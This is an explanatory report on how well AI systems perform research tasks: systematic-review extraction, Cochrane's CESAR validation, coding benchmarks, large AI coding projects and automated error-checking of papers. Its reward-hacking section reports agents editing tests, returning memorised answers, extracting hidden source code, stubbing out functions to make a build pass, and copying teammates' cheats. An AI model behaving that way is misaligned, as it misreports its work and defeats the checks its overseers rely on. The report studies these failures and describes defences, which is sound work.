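Omissions were far more common than inventions, although inventions get most of the attention. To catch an invented or wrong value, a reviewer can ask the system which sentence or table it came from and look there. An omission leaves a blank that looks the same as a blank for something the paper never reported, so the reviewer has to search the paper.

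Using two models can reduce checking, though by less than it may seem. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight papers about repeat knee surgery in children, with 48 fields to extract from each. Both models were fully correct on 315 of the 384 fields (82%). They were both right on every field about the study itself, such as its journal and year, 86% of the outcome fields, and 69% of the fields about the repeat operation.

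The paper's headline figure is that at least one model was right on 95.1% of fields, but its own breakdown gives 88.3%. More than one model was right on 315 fields and only one was right on another 24, for a total of 339.

Even the correct figure isn't what a reviewer needs, because a reviewer doesn't know which model is right. A natural approach is to check only the values on which the models disagree, which misses any mistake they share. The two models come from different companies but evidently still share many of their mistakes, since both were wrong on 15 fields and both only partly right on another 28. If they made the same mistake each time, checking disagreements would leave errors in 43 fields, or 11% of the total. Many of these were small omissions, such as a missing range next to a correct average.

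Having a person check everything works better. Cinar and colleagues cite a comparison on 63 studies in which people working from Claude's extractions were slightly more accurate than people working without AI (91% against 89%). Vivekanantha and colleagues report that working from the extractions also saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

### Appraising studies and writing the review

Reviewers appraise a study by judging how likely its design is to have biased its results, for instance because patients knew which treatment they were getting. The AI Search Evidence Wiki concludes that general-purpose language models have not been shown to agree with experts enough to make these judgments alone. Accepting a judgment when a person and a model agree may help with simple checklists, but it helps much less when the judgment depends on context.

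Some systems skip the separate stages and write a whole review or research report from a single question. Such a report can leave out important papers, cite papers that don't exist, or cite real papers that don't support the claim. A system can mostly avoid one of these errors and often make another, so an advertisement can quote an accurate figure and still mislead. Suppose a report has 50 claims with one reference each. One reference is invented, six real papers don't support the claims attached to them, and the report omits 20 of the 60 papers that an expert would have included. In this report, 98% of the references are real and 86% support their claims, but the report includes only 67% of the expert's papers.

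Invented references are the easiest of these errors to catch, because a program can look up each one in a bibliographic database. A system that copies references from its search results, rather than recalling them from training, also has less opportunity to invent them. Neither helps when the report misstates what a real paper found. Estimating how often that happens requires reading the cited passages for a random sample of claims. Finding relevant papers the report missed takes a separate search.

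Readers can't rely on the prose to reveal any of this. In a small interview study described in the wiki, researchers who used AI discovery and synthesis tools checked the sources themselves when they got confident answers with unclear origins.

### RAISE and Cochrane's platform study

Cochrane and its partner organisations' joint position on using AI in reviews relies on the RAISE guidance. Flemyng (2026), in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, summarises the position's four expectations. Reviewers remain responsible for their work, including the decision to use AI. They may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They must report its use fully, and people must oversee it.

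The third RAISE paper sorts AI uses into five categories, from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable". The three categories in between cover uses that need a person to verify the output, uses that need validation within the review, and uses that should only supplement established methods. The current advice for every tool that relies on a language model is to "proceed with mitigations", which means either verifying the output or validating the tool in the team's own review. Flemyng's reasons for rejecting a tool outright include a lack of published validation in a relevant context and performance claims that come only from its developer.

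Verification works well for extraction because a person can compare each value with the paper. In screening, checking every exclusion would use up most of the time saved, so a team will usually have to validate the system instead.

Cochrane is running a large validation of this kind, called CESAR. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol. Its design comes from platform trials in medicine, which test several treatments against one control group and can drop or add treatments along the way. In 10 to 15 updates of existing Cochrane reviews, teams do abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction in the conventional way, with two people working independently. CESAR compares their results with those of AI alone and of AI with human help.

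Cochrane chose two commercial tools to evaluate, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions, and has five more in reserve. *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, a set of slides from April 2026 by the lead investigator, Gartlehner, also describes running each fully automated task ten times in one day to see how stable recall is. The researchers will check whether extraction errors change the results of meta-analyses, which matters more than the number of errors. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his two institutions, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024.

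CESAR sets its thresholds in advance. For screening, it drops a tool if the tool's measured recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. The second rule removes tools whose recall is almost certainly below 95%, but doesn't show that the remaining tools reach that level. For example, of two tools with a measured recall of 90%, one that found 45 of 50 eligible studies would stay because its interval reaches 95.7%, while one that found 90 of 100 would be dropped because its interval reaches only 94.5%. A team deciding whether to rely on a tool should look at the lower end of the interval instead.

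The thresholds are also demanding by human standards. The lead of the gaze review identified 262 of 316 eligible studies, which falls well short of the second rule. The rule may still be fair, since the standard Cochrane process uses two people, and two people reached 98% in the gaze review. But the result shows that a single threshold can be too strict for one review and too lenient for another. Flemyng acknowledges that reviewers have not agreed on what counts as good enough, and CESAR changed its thresholds for extraction recall between April and June, from 90% and 98% to 92% and 97%.

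Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026 and results for later that year. The University for Continuing Education Krems, where Gartlehner leads the project, lists its end date as 30 November, but Cochrane does not appear to have published any results by early December. The results will apply most directly to updates of medical reviews, where the criteria are already settled and earlier teams have worked through the difficult cases.

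## Evidence on coding

Programming is one of the strongest areas for AI systems, probably because automated tests can grade the results. But these tests only check how a program behaves on particular inputs. A program can pass them all and still fail on unusual data or calculate the wrong quantity, so a research team needs to know what the tests behind a coding score cover.

### SWE-bench Verified

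SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI coding for a long time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works and why the company has stopped using it.

Each problem in the original SWE-bench is a real issue, such as a bug report, that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen, and the patch has to pass every test in both. The first set fails on the old code and checks whether the patch resolves the issue. The second set passes on the old code and checks whether the patch has broken anything those tests cover.

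Some of these tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI estimated that only 5–10% of the problems in this set were flawed.

That estimate now looks too low. OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior the issue didn't describe. For example, one original fix had resolved three issues, and the tests covered all three, but the model was given only one.

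Those 82 flawed problems are 16% of the full benchmark, and the problems OpenAI didn't audit may include more. A model that solved every fair problem and no flawed ones would therefore score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

Some models had also been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the issue didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then tested three models from different companies for memorised material, and each reproduced details of some problems or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one problem and its official fix when given only the problem's ID.

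Nobody outside the companies can easily tell how much these two problems offset each other. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation.

### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

Tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers are the developers who decide which changes go into a project. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues, and 265 of those patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without being told which patches came from AI.

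The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had originally merged all of them. To allow for this, METR divided the acceptance rate for AI patches by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were still 24 percentage points lower than the automatic test scores on average, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

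The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, which matters less to a scientist who will run a script once. They rejected others for breaking other code or failing to fix the problem, which the tests should have caught.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. They had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise their work. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and all five models are now old. METR suggests the gap makes the slowdown in its early-2025 developer trial slightly less surprising.

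Current systems still pass basic tests much more often than thorough ones. Snorkel AI publishes results for a benchmark of 36 programming problems, in which an agent extends its own program through a series of checkpoints (196 across all the problems). Orlanski defines the core score as the share of checkpoints where the program passes the core tests, and the "iso" score as the share where it passes all of that checkpoint's tests, regardless of earlier results. The strict score appears to count earlier failures too.

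| Model and scaffold | Core tests | All tests at the checkpoint | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 74% | 30% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 71% | 32% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 69% | 32% | 16% |

A user who tried only the main features would think about 70% of these programs worked. Fewer than half of those programs pass the full set of tests.

Newer benchmarks are designed to grade more of what maintainers care about. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and defined what they would accept. Cognition, which sells coding agents, reports that the benchmark's grading wrongly passes 81% fewer solutions than SWE-bench Pro's, and that even the best models it tested do poorly.

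### Code that runs and gives the wrong result

Most research code never reaches a maintainer, and its most dangerous errors don't stop it running. Suppose a team wants to estimate the effect of tutoring on test scores. Tutored pupils average 65 points and the others 60, so the correct estimate is 5 points. The data file records missing scores as −99, and scores are missing for 2% of the tutored pupils and 6% of the others. A script that treats −99 as a real score calculates averages of 61.7 and 50.5, and reports an effect of 11.3 points. The script runs without an error message, and the effect is in the direction the team expected.

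Programmers call this a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. The implicit rule here is that −99 isn't a score. The paper also notes that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

CORE-Bench tests a related skill, reproducing published results. An agent gets the code and data from a paper in computer science, social science or medicine. It has to install the code's dependencies, run the code, and answer questions about the results. The benchmark's developers declared it solved in December 2025, in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

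A week earlier, they had reported that the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored only 42% with their own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and it scored 78%. The developers had results with both scaffolds for three other Claude models.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
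| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 is the best of the four models with the CORE-Agent scaffold and the worst with Claude Code. The developers aren't sure why. Newer Claude models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

Carlini also found mistakes in the grading. The developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on those runs. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the grader accepted only that number and rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Some questions also had more than one valid interpretation. After checking the answers by hand, the developers marked eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth, which depended on a dataset that was no longer online. These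 changes raised the score to 95%.

These figures fit 35 correct answers out of 45 before the regrading and 42 out of 44 afterwards. (Adding eight to 35 would give 43, so one of the eight had presumably been marked correct already.) Changing the scaffold raised the same model's score by 36 percentage points, and regrading raised it by another 17, for a total of 53.

The developers point out that such grading errors were hard to notice when the best agents scored about 20%. Strong agents found correct solutions that the developers hadn't anticipated, and the grader rejected them.

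A model doesn't always do better with its developer's own scaffold. METR (2026) measured the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and found that Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, did no better than METR's default scaffolds. The scaffold that did best on CORE-Bench may therefore not be the best one for a team's own work.

CORE-Bench is also easier than reproducing papers in general. The developers left out papers whose code took more than 45 minutes to run and asked about only some of each paper's results. More importantly, an agent that reproduces a paper perfectly also reproduces its mistakes. If the tutoring script came from a published paper, the correct answer on CORE-Bench would be 11.3.

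### What made the biggest successes checkable

AI systems have completed some very large programming projects in 2026. In the most impressive ones, people could check the result without reading all of it.

Bun is a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at once. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

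The project could check the new code against an existing test suite and the original program. The suite has about 60,000 tests, which make more than a million individual checks. Bun's developers had written them in a third language, TypeScript, so the tests worked on the new version without changes. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, calls this "a crucial enabling factor". The original program showed what each new file was supposed to do. Separate copies of Claude also reviewed every change, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong.

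The new version passed the whole test suite on every platform before Sumner merged it. It still had 19 known regressions, which are faults the old version didn't have. In one case, Claude left a placeholder value in the code, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that limit. Sumner's team has fixed all 19 regressions. Nineteen is a small number for a program of this size, but it includes only the faults that somebody noticed.

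Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude made more than 30 open-source models of biological molecules run about four times faster on average, in just under four weeks. For this kind of work, the original software can serve as the reference program. A team can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare their predictions, which should match apart from small rounding differences.

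A formal specification states mathematically what a program must do, and a computer can check a proof that the program does it on every permitted input, including those nobody has tried. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs in them that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) explains that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, which runs programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find any that cause a crash. The researchers used these existing tests as a starting point for the specifications.

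According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these test programs, for inputs under 64 MB on a modelled computer. They show that the programs finish normally, without crashes, memory errors or failed internal checks. Ordinary testing could not establish this, however extensive, but the proofs don't show that the output is right. The tutoring script never crashes, so it could meet the same kind of specification and still report 11.3.

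To rule out that mistake, the specification would have to define the right answer. The researchers did this in one case, when they used Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows its published standard, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026). Few scientific analyses have a standard like this to check against.

A proof also covers only the parts of a system that it describes. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzz tested another verified version of zlib and found a memory error in the software that runs programs written in Lean, the language of the proof.

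### Reward hacking

An agent told to make the tests pass sometimes does so without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, it might edit the test file or write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar in METR's evaluation when it extracted hidden source code containing the answer.

A milder case occurred during the Bun port. Sumner had asked for all the code to compile, or translate into a runnable program. Claude began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. It stopped a few hours after Sumner changed the instructions.

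In data analysis, an agent can treat the expected result as a test to pass. An agent that knows a replication "should" find an effect of 0.42 could keep changing which participants it excludes until it gets 0.42, and every line of the final script might still look reasonable.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how often agents cheat and whether they copy each other. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code for specific test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could therefore pass the faulty test only by cheating.

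Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, but the pattern held for other OpenAI models.

| Model | No accepted cheats in view | One | Three |
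|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

The first figure for GPT-5.6 Luna is much higher than 7%, probably because one sentence in the team instructions said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In a separate experiment, agents that saw this sentence but no teammates' work cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents that saw neither. A lab could easily write such a sentence without meaning to encourage cheating.

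Cheats spread between agents even after an AI reviewer rejected them. The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated. These agents could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test. A warning from an honest teammate helped a lot if it came before the system had accepted the cheat, but much less afterwards.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result doesn't show that Claude models are generally safer.

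These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where honest code can usually pass the tests. They are more relevant when a test is wrong or the target can't be reached, such as when an agent tries to reproduce a published number that is itself a mistake. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents that started without seeing a cheat. These results suggest that a team that finds a cheat should remove it from the shared files and start a new session.

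### Checks for analysis code

Vaid recommends accepting an agent's work only after it passes hidden tests. A program that returns memorised answers for the visible tests will fail on new inputs. The hidden tests must be stored where the agent can't read them, and the team shouldn't give the agent a detailed report of each failure, because after several rounds the reports would reveal what the tests contain.

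Some useful hidden tests don't require knowing the right answer. Shuffling the rows of the tutoring data shouldn't change the result. Multiplying every valid score by ten should make the estimated effect exactly ten times as large. The faulty script would fail this test because the −99s would stay the same. If the team randomly reassigns which pupils count as tutored and repeats this many times, the average effect should be close to zero.

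Random test inputs usually find common errors but often miss rare ones. If a bug affects one input in a thousand, 59 random tests have only a 6% chance of triggering it. The team should therefore also test cases that are likely to cause trouble, such as missing values, duplicate records, and groups with only one member.

The team can use simulated data to test whether the whole analysis gives the right answer. They generate a dataset with a known effect, say 5 points, and check whether the script recovers it. A very large simulated sample helps because chance can then explain only a tiny difference from 5. The simulation has to include the awkward features of the real data, such as missing scores. If every simulated pupil has complete scores, the faulty script will correctly report 5 points and the team will miss the bug.

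Running the script on many simulated datasets also tests its confidence intervals. With 1,000 datasets, about 950 of the 95% intervals should contain the true effect. Suppose each pupil took five tests, any two scores from the same pupil have a correlation of 0.5, and the script treats all the scores as independent. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the script's intervals would be too narrow by a factor of √3, and only about 740 would contain the true effect. Checking only the estimates would miss this error, because they would still be right on average.

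Simulated data can't reveal a mistake in the script if the simulation contains the same mistake. A team that misunderstands how the school recorded its scores will probably build that misunderstanding into both.

An independent reimplementation can catch some of these mistakes. A second person or system writes the analysis from the written plan and the data documentation, without seeing the first script or its results, and the team compares the two outputs. Agents have made this much less work. A second system should use a different model from the first, and having a person write the most important part is better still.

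The two versions can disagree without either being wrong. For example, one might drop pupils with missing scores and find an effect of 5.1 points, while the other estimates the missing scores and finds 4.6. Such a disagreement shows that the plan left open a choice that the researchers should make themselves. They should make it before deciding which result to report, or they could end up choosing the method that gives the answer they prefer.

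## Evidence on checking data and finding errors

A correct script still gives a wrong result if somebody typed 56 when the answer on the questionnaire was 65. A team can ask an AI system to look for mistakes like this in the team's own data or in published papers, but the request can mean any of four jobs.

| Job | Example | Is there a definite right answer? | Can an ordinary program do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
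| Check entries against a source | Does the spreadsheet match the form? | Usually | Yes, if the source is machine-readable |
| Find implausible or inconsistent values | A patient goes home before being admitted | Yes for contradictions, no for unlikely values | Yes, once someone writes the rules |
| Recompute reported statistics | A paper reports 18 out of 60 as 35% | Yes | Yes |
| Find errors of reasoning or method | The two groups differed before the treatment began | Often not | Mostly not |

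An age of 104 may be real, so a program can only flag it for someone to look up. Other checks are conclusive. If 25 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.04, so a reported average of 3.47 means a number is wrong or the paper has left something out.

For rule-based checks like these, having the AI system write a program is usually better than having it read every row. The program applies the same rules to every row, and the team can inspect those rules. The AI system is still useful for reading scanned forms and free text, and for the fourth job.

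### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 entries and 1% of them are wrong. A checker catches 90% of the wrong entries and wrongly flags 2% of the correct ones. It raises 288 flags, of which 90 (31%) are real errors, and misses 10 errors. Most of the flags are false because there are 99 correct entries for every wrong one. If errors were ten times rarer, about 96% of the flags would be false.

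| | 1% of entries wrong | 0.1% of entries wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors flagged | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 198 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are real | 31% | 4% |
| Errors missed | 10 | 1 |
| Time to check the flags, at 3 minutes each | 14 hours | 10 hours |
| Checking time per error found | 10 minutes | 70 minutes |

Checking all 10,000 entries by hand would take 500 hours, so the checker saves a lot of work in both cases. Whether it is worth spending 70 minutes to find one error depends on how the error could affect the results.

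When errors are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching more errors. If the checker in the first column caught all 100 errors, 34% of its flags would be real. If it instead wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the correct entries, 82% of its flags would be real. A team can measure the false-alarm rate by running the checker on entries the team has already verified.

Missed errors are harder to measure. Only about one in a thousand unflagged entries is wrong, so a random sample of 300 would probably contain no errors. Measuring misses by planting known errors takes much less work.

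The same arithmetic applies to papers. A long paper might contain a thousand numbers, equations and citations, and a checker that wrongly flags 2% of them will raise about 20 false alarms even if the paper has no errors.

### Checks that use code or the original source

*sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that checks manuscripts. Its developers planted 68 broken references in real papers, such as citations with no entry in the bibliography, and the program caught 67 with no false alarms. It was much worse at checking whether cited papers exist. Many references had no standard identifier, so the program searched by title and often matched the wrong paper. These existence checks produced 1,334 of its 1,755 findings on 27 papers.

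Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested AI systems on 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They planted 357 errors, from slightly altered numbers to percentages that add up to more than 100. A panel of AI models judged whether each system's review had identified each error. The table shows the share of these errors that each of four systems caught in the astrophysics papers.

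| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% |
| Same model in Claude Code, detailed instructions | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% |
| Same model in Claude Code, one-sentence request | 9% | 42% | 19% | 44% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% |

Being able to run code helped the model check numbers and mathematics, but only when the instructions specified what to check. When given a one-sentence request for a referee report, the model wrote no scripts, although it had the same tools.

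To check a citation properly, a system has to open the cited paper. Claude Code could download papers but never did. Skepthical, which the same researchers developed, always retrieves them, and it caught far more citation errors in astrophysics. In machine learning it had no such advantage. It caught 53% there, while GPT-5.5 caught 58% without retrieval, probably because the models already knew that literature. A team in a less familiar field should therefore make retrieval compulsory. (Skepthical also combines models from three companies, so retrieval may not explain its whole lead.)

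Models can make wrong judgments even when they have the source. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models checking legal citations caught almost all the easy errors, but only 36.5% to 60.6% of the hard ones in court opinions. The models that caught more errors also tended to raise more false alarms.

Evidence on clinical records is more limited. Yesil Science's *AI Spotters Catch Radiology Text Errors in Seconds* (2026), a post on a health-AI company's blog, says that a general-purpose model found more of the internal errors in radiology reports than radiologists did, and worked almost ten times faster. Finding more errors doesn't necessarily save work, because most reports presumably contain none and someone would still have to check any false alarms.

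None of these results shows how well a system would clean a survey file. A team can test this by planting errors, and data files are among the easiest things to plant them in. A script can copy a verified file, swap digits in a few hundred random cells, move part of a column down a row, and convert one site's weights from kilograms to pounds. The team then compares the system's flags with the list of changes.

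### SPOT and later tests

Early results on finding errors in papers were poor. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The researchers found the errors through withdrawal notices and PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. The errors included 37 faulty equations or proofs, 27 duplicated or manipulated figures, 18 mismatches between reported values, and 9 of other kinds.

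Each model received a paper's text and images and had to list every error and its location. The best of the ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the known errors, and only 6% of the errors it reported matched a known error. Its performance also varied widely by type of error. Over four tries, o3 found 63% of the equation and proof errors at least once but none of the figure duplications. GPT-4.1 found 44% of the duplications but almost none of the equation errors.

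Newer systems do much better on part of this test. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 29 of SPOT's equation and proof errors, all from mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of them in a single run. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) found 90%. It uses the same model but divides a paper into segments and applies more computation to the difficult ones.

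The paper's comparison of these scores with SPOT's original 21% exaggerates the progress. The 21% covers every kind of error, including errors in the figures that o3 couldn't handle. The new grader was also more lenient than the original, accepting any logically equivalent description of an error. And the errors were public by 2026, so the newer model's training data may have included them, or PAT may have found them through web searches.

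PAT also reviewed more than 4,700 submissions to two computer science conferences before the deadline. Among the authors who answered a survey, 35% at one conference and 12% at the other said PAT had found a theoretical problem that took over an hour to fix. Only 65% and 56%, respectively, said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

The highest scores come from a test on clinical trial papers. Gomenyuk (2026), writing for the Russian science site N + 1, reports that 15 models found between 53% and 99% of the methodological errors, and that Claude Opus 5.5 found the most. Human reviewers had found about 27%. Two other Anthropic models did the grading, which could have favoured Opus 5.5, although they graded against a fixed answer key. The human figure is plausible, since *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only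 one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

A score of 99% doesn't show that the flags are worth reading, because a reviewer who listed every conceivable weakness would also find almost everything. In Hamroun's *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (2026), four models reviewed 200 articles published in 2026 by leading journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. They recommended major revision or rejection in 76% of their reviews, and the rate for individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100%. A model that recommends revision for every article doesn't help an editor decide which ones need it. When Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each article, the models caught between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws.

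### Planted errors and natural errors

Planted errors are easy to count because the researchers know where they are, but they may not resemble the mistakes people make. In one example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the "2.25× speed-up" in the abstract is changed to 2.5×, while the results section still has 2.25×. A system can catch this by comparing the two numbers. An author who had miscalculated the speed-up would probably have repeated the wrong figure throughout the paper, so the same comparison would not reveal the error.

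Planting good errors is also hard. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. Models caught nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important information. GPT-5.5 then caught the most, 71. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that some might be unreported.

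Planted errors are not always valid. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) audited 40 of its planted errors and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors.

Errors that authors have admitted are natural, but they include only those that somebody noticed and reported. SPOT's 27 figure problems and four errors in statistical reporting therefore don't show that figure problems are more common in science. Duplicated images may be easier for readers to notice, and the SPOT researchers removed some of them so they wouldn't dominate the set.

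Using both kinds of test can help a team estimate how many errors remain. Suppose a checker finds 40 confirmed natural errors and 80 of 100 planted ones. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 50 natural errors and about 10 remain. Litvak suggests a similar correction for each type of error, but points out that it fails for types no system catches.

### Unconfirmed flags and scans of published papers

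Son and colleagues counted every flag that didn't match a listed error as false. This is a harsh rule, because a paper with one acknowledged error may contain others that nobody has reported. Judging from its scores, o3 raised roughly 315 flags, of which 19 matched. If a quarter of the other 296 were real errors, its precision would be 30% instead of 6%. The researchers thought the flags were very unlikely to include unlisted errors, because experts in case studies found that the models made student-like mistakes.

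Later work suggests that unreported errors are common, at least in AI research. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a GPT-5 checker on 2,500 papers from three leading machine learning venues, looking only for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 possible mistakes per paper. The researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83%), most of which were minor mistakes. The checker also found 60% of 90 planted errors. If both rates apply generally, the average paper has about 6.5 objective mistakes.

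Both rates are uncertain because the researchers who confirmed the flags had built the checker. They also chose the 60 papers from those with at least one potentially serious flag, and precision may differ in the rest.

Asking a system whether a paper has errors is almost useless if nearly every paper contains some mistake. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) found that one small open model, Gemma 3 27B, reported "clear errors" in almost all the published articles it read. The number of articles flagged as having errors depended much more on the model than on the journal. A team should ask for specific errors, their locations, and how each one would change the conclusions.

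In November 2026, a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers, but nobody had checked the model's flags first. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, explains that the scan checked only 659 papers in depth. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few of the flags on papers he knew. The first was about a claim that simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous, but it was supported by evidence and wasn't an error. His few cases weren't a random sample, so they don't show what share of the 872 flags are wrong.

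In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports much better results. AI flagged mistakes in five of a few dozen papers, and all five flags were correct. With so few flags, the 95% confidence interval for precision is 48% to 100%. The fields also differ, because an expert can settle whether a proof is valid, whereas reasonable astrophysicists may disagree about how closely a simulation has to match the data.

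This difference also affects how to read false-alarm rates. When Zubeldia and colleagues ran their systems on unaltered papers, the leading systems' mathematics flags were clearly false 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% for general issues. This may be partly because a specific mathematical claim is easier to disprove than a vague complaint about method. Many flags that no one can disprove may still be too vague to act on.

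Having experts judge each flag is the best way to tell whether it is correct, but it takes a lot of time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, or almost ten minutes per criticism. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. About a quarter of the issues the AI reviewers raised did not appear in the human reviews, so a test that used those reviews as its answer key would have counted all of these issues as false alarms.

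### Using one AI to check another

A second AI system can reduce human checking by filtering the first one's flags. In the example with 288 flags, suppose the second system keeps 90% of the real errors and only 2% of the false alarms. If its mistakes are independent of the first system's, it leaves 81 real errors and 4 false alarms, so 95% of the remaining flags are real. But if it repeats the first system's mistake on half of the false alarms, about 101 false alarms remain and only 45% of the flags are real. In both cases, the filter also discards nine real errors.

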